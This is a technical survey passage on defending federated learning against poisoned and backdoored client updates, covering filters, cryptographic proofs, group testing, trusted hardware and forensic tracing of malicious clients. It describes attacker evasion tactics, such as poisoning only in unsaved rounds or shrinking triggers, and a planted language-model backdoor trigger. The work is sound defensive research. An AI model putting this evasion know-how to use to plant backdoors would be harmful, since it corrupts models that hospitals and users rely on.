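The table shows how many of the 20 clients the attacker needed to break each defence. Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as broken if the attack success rate exceeds 50%, and they tested up to eight malicious clients. Median of means averages the updates in random groups and takes the median of those averages. Multi-Metrics scores updates on three measures of distance and keeps the best-scoring 30%.

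| Filter | Attackers needed, filter alone | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success rate with fine-tuning | Accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

Three of the combinations resisted the attack even when 40% of clients were malicious, and the same three resisted it when clients had different mixes of labels. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning helps. With eight attackers, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time against FLAME alone, so the improvement is very large, though accuracy fell by about five points.

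The defences only partly stopped this attack. The model still gave the attacker's answer on 14 to 36% of triggered pictures, compared with 3 to 4% for most ordinary attacks. The attacker also optimised its updates against the filter alone. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the filter is also the best on the filter and fine-tuning together, but they haven't shown that their attacks on the filters are the best possible. All the tests used images, so it isn't clear how well the defences would work for a language model.

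### Looking for several kinds of evidence

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, September 2026) describes a defence called FedMAST, based on the idea that an attacker who hides one sign of a backdoor tends to leave another. For example, an attacker may keep the update small overall but concentrate the change in the last few layers.

The server measures 22 features of each update, including its length, its direction and how the change is spread across layers. It uses them to calculate three scores. The first measures how unusual the update is within the round, the second checks certain pairs of features for unusual combinations, and the third compares the update with ones that the server accepted earlier. For the first two, the cut-off is

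median score + 3 × 1.4826 × (median distance from the median)

which a few extreme clients can't shift much. The third uses a similar cut-off. The server normally rejects an update that exceeds at least two of the three cut-offs. It also tracks slow drift in each client's updates over repeated appearances, and can reject a client for drift alone. If a round as a whole looks suspicious, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the accepted updates instead of the average.

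In tests of FedMAST on CIFAR-10, the server picked ten of 100 clients per round, and one to four of the ten were malicious. Across six published backdoor attacks, the attack success rate over the last 100 rounds was between 0.9 and 2.6%, and the model's accuracy was between 94.0 and 95.8%. Three of these attacks were also tested against FLAME and succeeded between 85 and 95% of the time. In a test of one attack with five malicious clients out of ten, the success rate against FedMAST rose to 8.2%.

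Subramanian and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how FedMAST works. The attack succeeded 0.95% of the time against FedMAST and 26.2% of the time against FLAME. This attacker can't see the real honest updates, so it estimates them by training stand-in models. It also can't see the server's records and cut-offs, which makes it much weaker than the attacker in *Hammer and Anvil*. The researchers didn't test an attacker that directly tries to avoid the drift score. This is an important gap, because removing that score raised one attack's success rate from 1.2% to 24.1%.

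FedMAST also depends on stable identifiers. An attacker who keeps registering new clients never builds up a record of drift, and Subramanian and colleagues leave this case to future work. Their main tests began with records from 50 rounds without attackers. When the server started without such records, it accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds and rejected all later ones.

Mármol Campos and colleagues did not test their defence, FLAegis, in this way in their August 2025 paper. They assumed that attackers don't know how the server combines updates. The server converts each client's parameters into a string of symbols by dividing their range into 45 bands, which is meant to exaggerate small differences. It then compares the strings and groups similar clients. If it finds more than one group, it splits the clients in two and discards the smaller part. Finally, for each parameter,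 it takes the value around which the remaining clients' values cluster most densely.

With 40% of 50 clients malicious, FLAegis reached between 81.5 and 83.9% accuracy on handwritten characters, depending on the attack, compared with 84.5% for plain averaging without attackers. The attacks were designed to reduce overall accuracy, so the experiments give no attack success rate and don't show whether FLAegis stops backdoors. It did worst when the malicious clients all copied one honest client with unusual data, because each copy matched a genuine update and only the number of copies was suspicious.

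### Which honest clients the new filters reject

Both FedMAST and FLAegis reject many honest clients. With no attackers present, FLAegis flagged 18% to 24% of clients. This hardly affected the model's average accuracy, presumably because the remaining clients had enough similar data.

FedMAST rejected 13.5% of honest updates overall, but it rejected those from five clients 69.2% of the time. In one experiment that Subramanian and colleagues examined more closely, the most frequently rejected clients had about as balanced a mix of labels as the others. An operator therefore couldn't have identified them in advance by asking each client how many examples of each label it had.

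Overall accuracy in that experiment fell by only half a point during the attack, but this doesn't show whether the model worked well for the rejected clients. A hospital with unusual patients could contribute to every round and still receive a model that had learned almost nothing from them. An operator can check for this by counting rejections per client and asking those rejected most often to help test the model separately on their data. Subramanian and colleagues suggest adjusting the cut-offs for each client, which might reduce mistaken rejections but would also let an attacker gradually make its own updates look normal.

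## Checking updates that the server cannot see

The filters described so far need individual updates, but secure aggregation gives the server only the total. Five clients that send 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.15 and 5.00 produce a total of 5.55, and so do five clients that each send 1.11. The server can't compute a median from the total alone, or later identify which client sent the 5.00.

Hiding updates under noise leads to a similar conflict. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) points out that when clients add their own noise, honest updates differ more from one another, which weakens filters that look for outliers.

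Several methods allow partial checks of updates that the server cannot see. Clients can prove facts about an update without revealing it, the server can test the summed updates of small groups of clients, or the filter can run where the operator cannot see the updates.

### Proving that a hidden update obeys a rule

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, used such proofs to enforce a limit on the length of hidden updates. For each entry w of its update, the client sends a commitment

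g^w × h^r

where g and h are public and r is the client's random mask. With numbers of realistic size, the server can't work out w, and the client can't later pretend that it committed to a different number. Multiplying two clients' commitments gives g^(w₁ + w₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂), which is a commitment to the sum. The server can therefore multiply all the commitments, learn the total of the masks through the usual protocol, and recover the total of the updates. A client can't prove one update and submit another, because the same commitments serve both purposes.

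The client then proves that every entry lies within a range. For example, it can show that an entry can be written with eight binary digits, which means the entry is a whole number from 0 to 255. To prove a limit on the update's overall length, the client also commits to the square of each entry and shows that the squares add up to less than the limit squared. It still needs the range proof because the protocol keeps only remainders after division by a fixed number. If that number were 100, an entry of 50 would add nothing to the sum of squares, because 50² = 2,500 leaves a remainder of 0.

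The server can't measure how long honest updates are, so it can ask clients to report the lengths of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. A minority of clients that lie can't move the median very far.

These proofs take a lot of computation and bandwidth. For an update with 262,000 entries, the length proof took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 seconds on a weaker one. Each client sent 75 MB, or 72 times as much as without protection, and the server spent about 20 seconds checking each client.

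If the limit applies to single entries instead of overall length, the server can check a random sample of entries, picked after the clients have committed. If 0.5% of the entries break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has less than a 1 in 100 million chance of missing all of them. Sampling cut the client's time from 154 seconds to 9. Lycklama and colleagues think an attack that changes far fewer entries would have to be extremely sophisticated. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) objects to sampling in a similar system because changing one or a few entries by a large amount can corrupt a model. This objection seems right to me, since nothing limits the size of an entry that the sample misses.

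*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets the server enforce any public rule that applies to one update at a time. Each client splits its update and a proof that the update follows the rule into shares, and gives one to each of the other clients. They check their shares and publish short summaries, which the server combines to learn only whether the update passed. This works if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. The server publishes a list of rejected clients, and an honest client on the list can use the public record to show that its proof was valid.

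A round of EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds with 100 clients and 1,000 numbers per update. Larger updates are a problem. An image model's updates had to be compressed from 273,000 numbers to 10,000, which reduced accuracy by about 7%, and each client still transferred 132 MB.

ACORN avoids most of this traffic by using a single short commitment for the whole update. Bell and colleagues compared the systems for 1,000 clients, 5% of them malicious, with 262,144 entries in each client's update. The figure for EIFFeL is an extrapolation.

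| System | Data per client | Response to a cheating client |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.7 MB | None |
| RoFL | Over 51 MB | Flags a client whose proof fails, but false masks can ruin the round |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB | Names and removes the client |
| ACORN-detect | 1.0 MB | Abandons the round |
| ACORN-robust | 1.4 MB | Names and removes the client |

Abandoning the round when a client cheats protects the model, but it lets a single client stop training by cheating every time. ACORN-robust avoids this but needs more than ten exchanges between server and clients, each of which has to wait for slow phones. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of exchanges to three in *Armadillo*. They also argue that the privacy claims of RoFL and ACORN against a dishonest server don't hold once the proofs are included. Armadillo itself assumes an honest-but-curious server.

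Most of these systems check only length or the size of entries. Others can compare a hidden update with a trusted one, as *FLTrust* does. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), clients prove that their hidden models are close to the server's reference model in both distance and direction. But *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing proofs support few rules and often depend on public validation data. Krum is even harder to apply to hidden updates because it compares clients' updates with one another. An earlier system, BREA, ran a version of Krum on hidden updates, but it revealed the distance between every pair of clients' updates.

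### Why a backdoor can pass the proof

A valid length proof shows that an update is short, but many poisoned updates are also short. An attacker can train normally on wrongly labelled examples and then truthfully prove that the resulting update is within the length limit.

Lycklama and colleagues tested how much damage such an attacker could do. The attacker controlled one client in every round, out of 30 for handwritten digits and 40 for CIFAR-10. The length limit stopped attacks that tried to replace the model in a single round and kept backdoors on common inputs, such as green cars, below a 10% success rate. Backdoors on rare inputs succeeded more often. One that made the model read European-style sevens as ones reached 50% after 75 rounds, and one that labelled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks took 500 rounds to reach the same rate.

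These edge-case attacks target rare inputs, so few honest updates correct the error. Adding an artificial trigger to common pictures made them similarly rare, and the attack then worked on them too.

Lycklama and colleagues argue that an attacker would need to control over 1% of all clients to take part in enough rounds, which is hundreds of thousands of devices in a large phone system. The argument doesn't apply to a small group of hospitals, where every client takes part in every round.

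### Testing overlapping groups

Group testing was designed to find a few infected people without testing each person individually. Laboratories mix several people's samples, and a negative result clears everyone in the mixture. A server can test updates the same way by running secure aggregation separately for several overlapping groups of clients.

Suppose there are seven clients, numbered in binary from 001 to 111. Each group contains the clients with a 1 in one position.

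| Group | Clients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First digit is 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Fails |
| Second digit is 1 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | Passes |
| Third digit is 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | Fails |

If there is exactly one culprit and the tests are correct, the culprit's number is 101 in binary, which is client 5. Three tests are enough to find one culprit among seven clients. But clients 1 and 4 together would produce the same results, and clients 2 and 5 together would make all three groups fail, which would wrongly identify client 7.

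In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025) designed groups that can handle several culprits and some incorrect tests. They put 15 clients into eight groups of four, so each client belongs to about two groups. The server measures how well each group's combined model does on 100 labelled examples and summarises its last layer in one number. It then clusters the groups by these two values and passes only the cluster with the best average performance.

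The server then decodes the results by calculating, for each client, how well they fit with that client being malicious, assuming that each test has a 5% chance of being wrong. A cautious version of the decoder estimates how many clients are malicious and flags that many of the most suspicious ones. A stricter version flags every client above a threshold, so it misses fewer malicious clients but flags more honest ones.

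The table shows error scores when malicious clients mislabeled one class of picture. The score is half the share of all clients that the server misclassifies, averaged over runs with different numbers of malicious clients.

| Data | Group tests that were wrong | Error score, cautious version | Error score, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.4% | 8.1% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.2% | 8.8% | 13.8% |
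| Skin lesions | 19.5% | 8.8% | 19.8% |

These scores look better than they are. A score of 8.8% means the server misclassified between two and three of the 15 clients on average. By comparison, a server that flags nobody when there are three culprits scores 10%.

The effect on the model is stronger evidence that the method helps. With five malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the undefended model misclassified nearly 40% of horses as deer. The cautious version of the method reduced this to 18.3%, and the stricter version reduced it to 5.3%. On the skin-lesion data, the server also removed honest clients with very unusual data, so a flag does not prove that a client is malicious. Removing these honest clients sometimes improved the model.

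The test could also miss a backdoor that responds only to a trigger, because the results on the server's 100 clean examples could stay unchanged. The experiments instead used wrong labels, which reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. The server in these experiments tested the groups in only one round, so an attacker could avoid detection by behaving honestly in that round. Testing more often would help, but the testing round needs about twice the usual traffic.

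Smaller groups also give clients less privacy. Xhemrishi and colleagues proved that no combination of the group totals isolates fewer than four clients, so their design is as private as secure aggregation with four clients instead of 15. The proof covers only the group totals. If the server in the seven-client example removes client 5 and then collects the total of the other six clients' unchanged updates, it can subtract the second group's total to get the sum for clients 1 and 4 alone. Clients could reduce this risk by training again before they contribute to the final total.

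Even the total of four clients' updates can reveal a lot, as the November 2026 attack on other clients' text showed. Groups of four may be adequate for hospitals with thousands of records each, but they are risky for clients with little data.

A design with 30 clients used 12 groups of six. The decoder's computation grows exponentially with the number of groups, so the method suits institutions better than phones. *SMTFL* (2025) describes a simpler scheme that scores groups of three clients and reshuffles the groups in later rounds. This gradually separates culprits from the honest clients who shared their groups.

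### Filtering in trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment can decrypt individual updates and run any of the usual filters on them while the operator sees only the output. This avoids the overhead of proofs and the restriction to simple rules. However, the operator still controls which messages reach the hardware and can sometimes restore an earlier saved state, making the program repeat a step.

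*DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an operator could extract individual updates by rerunning the aggregation program on different sets of updates. If the program outputs a plain total, the operator runs it once with everyone's updates and once without the target's, then subtracts. Krum makes the attack even easier because its output is one client's unaltered update. The operator leaves out one client at a time until the output changes. The client just left out must be the one Krum had chosen, so the earlier output was that client's update. The operator then removes that client permanently and repeats the process with the rest.

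The operator can also rerun client selection until it gets a group it wants. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the operator repeatedly excludes clients who have pictures of trucks, and the finished model recognises trucks poorly.

Wu and colleagues' remedy uses trusted hardware on several servers, which together keep a log that nobody can roll back. Before combining the updates, the lead server has to collect reports from the others about which ones arrived, so it can't quietly drop a client. They ran the system on 50 cloud machines with up to 3,400 clients, and it was about as fast as a single trusted server. Google's key service, which records each program's progress, addresses the same danger of repeated runs. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), the clients themselves check that the hardware is using the correct saved state.

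### Filtering across several parties

Clients can avoid relying on special hardware by splitting each update between two servers. To submit 9 modulo 100, a client could send 62 to one server and 47 to the other. Each share is a random number on its own, but the two servers can add their shares and jointly check the hidden update. *SecureFed* (2025) describes ELSA, which uses two servers in this way to detect malicious behaviour.

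The privacy guarantee fails if the servers pool their shares. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, consider the arrangement unrealistic for a company like theirs, because an independent organisation would have to do half the computing for a model it has no interest in. Lycklama and colleagues heard from industry that companies had struggled to set this up even with an outside non-profit. A group of hospitals should find it easier, because it already has several independent members with a stake in the model.

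Giskard has no central server and spreads the work over small committees of participants. It finds the median by counting how many values are at or below a given number. With the five changes from the start of this section, the participants first answer whether their value is at most 1. Four answer yes, so the median is at most 1. Only two answer yes when the number is 0.12, so the median is higher than that. Further questions narrow it down to 0.15.

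The committees add up the answers without seeing any individual one, and they add noise to each count for differential privacy. Touat and colleagues tested the system with up to a million participants. The system tolerates just under a quarter of participants being malicious, but it still has the median's weakness of ignoring honest clients with unusual data.

### What the operator learns and whom it can name

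| Method | What the server learns | Attacks it catches | Whether it can name a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | The total, and whether each update obeys the rule | Oversized updates, or whatever else the rule forbids | Yes, if the proof fails and the protocol identifies cheaters |
| Group testing | The total for each group | Attacks that reduce a group's accuracy on the test examples | Probably, but with mistakes |
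| Trusted hardware | The program's output, if the hardware holds and the operator can't repeat steps | Whatever the chosen filter catches | Only if the program reports rejected clients |
| Several servers | The agreed result, if the servers don't collude | Whatever the joint check catches | Only if the protocol reveals who failed |

For a large phone system, I would combine trusted hardware with a length limit, since the hardware can apply the limit without proofs. For a few dozen institutions, group testing is simpler to set up and gives the operator a list of suspects, but the members have to accept the loss of privacy.

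The hardest case is a backdoor that passes every check and is discovered only after release. Length proofs would not help the server identify a suspect, because every client's proof would be valid. A server that had kept its group totals could rebuild each group's model and test it on the newly discovered trigger. If there was a single culprit and the backdoor appeared only in the first and third groups of the seven-client example, client 5 would again be the suspect. This would work only if the culprit had sent a poisoned update in the round when the server collected the group totals, and that one update was strong enough to show up in the group's model.

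## Tracing a poisoned model back to the clients responsible

Suppose a hospital notices that a released model classifies an obviously cancerous scan as healthy. The operator wants to know whether someone planted the error and, if so, which clients did it. The filters used during training have failed, but the operator now has an input that triggers the backdoor. Tracing methods start from this input and search the training records for the clients whose updates caused the error.

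### Tracing poisoned examples in central training

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) addresses an easier version of the problem, in which a company has all the training data in one place. The method starts by treating every training example as possibly poisoned, then removes clean examples until only the poisoned ones remain.

For each example, the method computes a gradient that estimates how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that example. Poisoned examples tend to have similar gradients, so the method sorts the data into two clusters by gradient. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget one cluster, training it to give every label equal probability on those examples and its usual answers on the rest. If the copy is at least as confident in the attacker's answer as before, the method discards that cluster as clean and splits the remaining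 data again.

In one test on CIFAR-10, the loss for the attacker's answer was 0.09, so the model was very confident in it. Making the model forget an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, while making it forget the poisoned cluster raised the loss to 6.91. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it flagged at least 96.8% of all poisoned examples.

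A federated server can't use tracing methods that need the training examples, because it doesn't have the clients' data. Making the model forget one client at a time can also fail. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) points out that if two clients plant the same backdoor, it can survive when the model forgets either one, so both look innocent.

### How FLForensics scores each client

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces FLForensics, a method that works from model updates instead of training examples. During training, the server saves checkpoints, which are copies of the global model and every client's update from certain rounds. In most experiments, it saved one round in ten.

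Let x be the misclassified input and y the label the attacker wanted. The loss ℓ(x, y; w) measures how far the prediction for x is from y when the model has parameters w. A successful attack lowers this loss during training, and FLForensics estimates how much each client contributed to the decrease.

The estimate uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a small change in a curve by a straight line. If wₜ is the global model in round t and wₜ₊₁ is the next one, then

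ℓ(x, y; wₜ₊₁) ≈ ℓ(x, y; wₜ) + ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Adding these changes over all rounds gives the total fall in the loss. To get one client's share, the server acts as if that client's update, gₜ, were the only one in the round. The client's influence score is

s = − sum over saved rounds of α × ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ

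where α is the learning rate that the server applies to updates. The sum covers only the saved rounds in which the client took part.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient is (−2, 1) and α is 1. A client that sends (0.3, −0.1) changes the loss by about −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7, so this round adds 0.7 to its score. A client that sends (−0.1, 0.2) raises the loss by about 0.4, so the round subtracts 0.4 from its score.

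In their experiments, Jia and colleagues first scaled every update to length 1, so the scores depended only on the updates' directions. An attacker can't hide by sending smaller updates, but a very large update sent once, as in model replacement, also counts no more than an ordinary one.

### Telling culprits from honest clients

An honest client can also get a high score. If the attacker's label is "bird", an honest client with many photographs of birds also pushes the model towards answering "bird", including on the attacked picture. In a version of the method that used only the first score, the server wrongly flagged 10% to 16% of honest clients in 13 of 15 tests.

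FLForensics therefore computes a second score, s′, using the same formula and label but a neutral input, such as a picture of random noise. The bird photographer's updates make "bird" more likely on this input too. A malicious client's updates mostly affect inputs with the trigger, so its second score should be low.

The server then groups clients with similar pairs of scores using HDBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. It drops every cluster whose average s is negative. To set a threshold, it divides the sum of all s′ scores in the remaining clusters by the sum of their s scores. It then flags any cluster whose own ratio of s′ to s is at or below the threshold.

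In the following example, each client stands for a whole cluster.

| Client | s, attacked input | s′, neutral input | s′/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Honest, with many examples of the target label | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Honest, with few examples of it | −0.1 | −0.2 | Dropped |

The server drops the third client because its first score is negative. The threshold is

(0.1 + 0.7) / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.62

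Only the malicious client has a ratio below 0.62, so the server flags that client alone.

HDBSCAN can also leave some clients outside every cluster, and the server compares each of these with the threshold individually. The published procedure doesn't check the sign of their first score. An honest client with scores of (−0.1, 0.2) would have a ratio of −2 and be flagged, although its updates worked against the attack. An operator could fix this by also dropping unclustered clients whose first score is negative.

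### When there was no attack

The threshold is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one cluster always falls at or below it. Without the malicious client in the example, the threshold would be 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. This equals the second client's ratio, so the server would flag an honest client for an ordinary mistake.

Jia and colleagues therefore suggest a test for whether an attack caused the error. If every remaining cluster has a ratio between 0.2 and 5, the attacked and neutral inputs affect the scores in much the same way, so the server treats the error as ordinary. In the example, the malicious client's ratio is outside this range, at 0.125, compared with 1.4 for the honest client.

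The test correctly classified 96% of 50 attacked inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary errors. That is a good result for a single investigation, but even accurate models make many ordinary errors. If an operator ran the test on 1,000 of them, it would misclassify about 20 as attacks, and each could lead to a false accusation. The operator should therefore have another reason to suspect an attack, such as several strange errors that share an unusual feature.

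### How well it worked

Jia and colleagues used four image datasets and one of tweets. The experiment on pictures of fruit from ImageNet had 40 clients, and the other four had 100 each. In every experiment, 20% of clients were malicious, and training took between 1,000 and 2,000 rounds.

The table compares FLForensics with FLDetector, which looks for inconsistent clients during training. Each cell gives the share of clients classified correctly, first by FLDetector and then by FLForensics. In the first attack, malicious clients trained on pictures or tweets with a trigger and sent their updates without boosting them.

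| Data | Trigger attack | A Little Is Enough | Edge-case attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 16% / 98% |
| Clothing | 87% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 39% / 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 96% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 16% / 100% |
| Tweets | 2% / 98% | 1% / 100% | 8% / 97% |
| Fruit | 48% / 100% | 8% / 100% | 75% / 95% |

A server that flagged nobody would score 80%, and FLDetector scored below that in 13 of the 15 tests. Where it scored 0%, it flagged every honest client and cleared every malicious one. FLForensics missed malicious clients in only two tests, both edge-case attacks that rarely worked. It missed two of 20 on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded 17% of the time, and one of eight on the fruit pictures, where it succeeded 28% of the time.

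The comparison is somewhat unfair to FLDetector, which has to judge clients before anyone has seen the attack, but it shows how much a single attacked input helps. Jia and colleagues also adapted the method from *Poison Forensics* and gave it direct access to the clients' training data. The adapted method classified between 60% and 100% of clients correctly, so FLForensics did better overall with less information.

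Tracing also worked when the server used robust aggregation. On CIFAR-10, the trigger attack succeeded at least 64% of the time against the trimmed mean, the median, FLTrust and FLAME. FLForensics then identified every malicious client under all four rules, though it also flagged about 4% of honest clients under FLAME.

Malicious clients were harder to find when data differed more between clients. When 70% of each label's examples went to a single group of clients, up from 50% in the main tests, FLForensics missed 15% of malicious clients but flagged no honest ones. It missed 5% when 40% of clients were malicious.

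### Attackers who try to avoid tracing

An attacker who knows about FLForensics can attack less often or use a trigger that leaves fainter traces. The table shows some results on CIFAR-10.

| Attacker's change | Attack success rate | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack every fifth round | 73.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack every tenth round | 11.6% | 0% | 12.5% |
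| Attack in half of rounds, at random | 54.5% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Attack in a fifth of rounds, at random | 20.0% | 35% | 1.3% |
| Put the trigger in random places | 10.2% | 30% | 0% |
| Shrink the trigger to 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1% | 100% | 12.5% |

Evading FLForensics mostly made attacks less successful. Jia and colleagues conclude that it traces any attack that works reasonably well, which is fair for most of these tests. But an attacker might be satisfied with a 20% success rate, particularly if a third of the malicious clients go untraced and can attack again.

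A more worrying attacker would behave honestly whenever the server saves a checkpoint. If the server saves every tenth round, a client could poison its updates in the other nine, and its saved updates would look normal. The paper reports no test of this. Its periodic attacks took place every second, fifth or tenth round, so they may have coincided with the saved rounds. A server can make this evasion much harder by choosing at random which rounds to save and keeping the choice secret until the updates have arrived.

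The mathematical guarantees don't cover such an attacker either. Jia and colleagues prove that the gap s′ − s is no larger for a malicious client than for an honest one, but they assume that every client takes part in every saved round. They also assume that the straight-line approximation is exact, and that malicious updates in those rounds always help the attack at least as much as honest updates.

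Even then, a smaller gap doesn't always mean a smaller ratio. Suppose a malicious client scores (0.8, −0.1) and an honest one scores (0.2, −0.1). The threshold is −0.2 / 1.0 = −0.2, so the server clears the malicious client, whose ratio is −0.125, and flags the honest one, whose ratio is −0.5. The paper's definition of an attack rules this out if the neutral input is a real example of the target label, because honest clients should then have a second score of at least zero. But the main experiments used random noise, which has no such guarantee. In tests, real examples and random noise gave nearly the same results, so the problem may be rare.

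### The risk of accusing honest clients

In the main tests, FLForensics flagged at most 3.8% of honest clients, or three out of 80. Other tests gave higher rates:

| Test | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|
| Main tests | 0 to 3.8% |
| Poisoned pictures with correct labels | 6.3% |
| Edge-case attack on a server that uses FLAME | 10% |
| Attacks that almost never worked | 12.5% |

The attacks in the last two rows were weak, so the method had little to find. An operator who has identified the trigger can add it to other inputs and measure how often the backdoor works. If it rarely works, the list of suspects is much less reliable.

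The share of malicious clients also affects what proportion of accusations are correct. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, a method that catches all of them and wrongly flags 4% of honest clients will flag about 23 clients. If 1% of 10,000 clients are malicious, a method with the same error rates would flag 100 malicious clients and 396 honest ones. Jia and colleagues tested no share below 10%, arguing that attacks with fewer malicious clients don't work. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor worked with a far smaller share, though the server had no defences.

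Tracing may correctly identify a client whose operator meant no harm, for example if the client fine-tuned on a contaminated public dataset. If every client used that dataset, their scores would be similar, and the server might find no separate group of responsible clients.

An attacker could also try to frame an innocent data provider by crafting a misclassified input that makes the tracing method point to them. Shan and colleagues call this a "false flag" attack and recommend that a human confirm any result before the operator acts on it. Rose and colleagues note that false accusations can have legal consequences and suggest cryptographic commitments to protect against false reports. Jia and colleagues leave crafted inputs to future work.

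Attackers can also distort some contribution scores while taking part in training. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious client raises its own score and changes the ranking of honest clients without harming the model. The attack targets scores that measure how much each client helped, so it doesn't show that FLForensics would fail. It is still a reason to test whether similar manipulation works against FLForensics.

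One safeguard is to wait for repeated evidence before identifying a client. *VeilFL* (2026) describes a system for anonymous clients whose updates must stay within set limits. A committee can identify a client only after the system has linked several separate violations to that client, since one violation may be an accident. Waiting for repeated flags could also help with tracing, but the flags aren't fully independent, because an honest client with unusual data might look suspicious for the same reason every time.

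### What the server has to store

For CIFAR-10, 150 checkpoints from 100 clients took up 15.2 GB. That is 15,000 updates of about 1 MB each, because the model is very small. For a model with a billion parameters at two bytes each, every update takes 2 GB, so the same records would need

2 GB × 100 clients × 150 checkpoints = 30,000 GB, or 30 TB

A data centre can store that much, though keeping it for every model would be expensive. The server can save space by keeping fewer checkpoints. In the CIFAR-10 test, 50 checkpoints worked as well as 150. With only 10, FLForensics found every malicious client but also flagged 3.8% of honest ones. If 10 checkpoints worked as well for the larger model, they would take 2 TB. The server needs far less space when clients exchange adapters, since 15,000 adapters with 10 million parameters each would take 300 GB.

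Rose and colleagues reduce storage in another way. Data owners split their training data into secret shares among several servers, which jointly train the model without seeing the data. The servers keep only gradients from the last layer and compress them with random projections, which shorten lists of numbers while roughly preserving the angles between them. To trace an error, the servers compare its gradient with those of each owner's examples and combine the closest matches into a score for that owner. Using only the closest matches avoids averaging a few poisoned examples with thousands of clean ones, and the method still works when the poisoned examples are spread across several owners.

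The privacy risk of keeping checkpoints may be harder to accept than the storage they require. Someone who later broke into the server would get updates from many rounds, along with the global models needed to reconstruct training data from them. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this risk and assume that nobody compromises the server.

Under secure aggregation, the server never has the individual updates that FLForensics needs. If it has totals for small groups, as in FedGT, it could still calculate a score for each group, because applying the basic formula to a total gives the same result as applying it to each update and adding the scores. However, it couldn't scale each client's update to the same length first. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for coding assistants, whose developers don't keep the gradients that federated tracing methods rely on.

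### Phones and small groups of institutions

FLForensics needs each client to appear in several checkpoints. It worked when the server chose only 10% of clients in each round, but in that experiment the server saved a checkpoint for all 1,500 rounds, so a typical client appeared in about 150 of them. The phones that trained Gboard's Japanese model took part about 2.3 times each on average. If Google had saved a checkpoint for one round in ten, nearly four in five of those phones would have appeared in none. Without stable identifiers, the server also couldn't have added up a phone's scores across rounds.

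Hospitals take part in every round, but there may be too few of them to form clusters. In these experiments, HDBSCAN required at least seven clients per cluster. The fruit experiment had only eight malicious clients, so Jia and colleagues entered every client's scores twice to help the method find groups. In *FedAttr*, Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026) tried FLForensics with 10 clients, and the clustering step treated all of them as noise.

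With four hospitals, an investigator could skip the clustering and compare the pairs of scores directly. The malicious client in the worked example stands out this way. But the published accuracy figures wouldn't apply to this comparison, and one unusual hospital among four is weak evidence of an attack.

### Tracing the output of language models

A language model produces a sequence of tokens instead of a single label, so an investigator has to trace many small decisions. *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) describes an earlier method for classifiers that provides a starting point. The method uses the fact that FedAvg averages the clients' parameters. A neuron's output before its activation function is therefore the weighted average of what the clients' versions of that neuron would output for the same input.

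Suppose two clients have equal weight, and a neuron outputs 4 in the first client's model and 1 in the second's. The same neuron in the global model outputs 2.5, of which 2 comes from the first client. The method multiplies each contribution by a gradient that measures how strongly the neuron affects the prediction, then adds up the results for each client.

*TraceFL* reports 99% accuracy in finding the responsible client, but it defines "responsible" as having trained on the predicted label. If a model mislabels a tumour scan as healthy, the method could point to the honest hospital with the most healthy scans. FLForensics uses its neutral input to avoid this mistake.

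*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models. It calculates the clients' contributions to each generated token, using only some of the later layers to save time, and adds them up over the whole answer. Common words such as "I'm" are little help in telling clients apart because all clients start from the same pretrained model, but small differences accumulate over a sentence.

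For the tests, backdoors were planted at chosen clients so that the responsible clients were known in advance. In one example, a medical question containing "!!badmagic!!" made the model refuse to answer. The method identified the right clients 98.6% of the time on average across four models and four subject areas, and over 92% of the time with 55 clients. However, it compares client models from a single round, so it would have no model to examine from a client that planted a backdoor earlier and then left.

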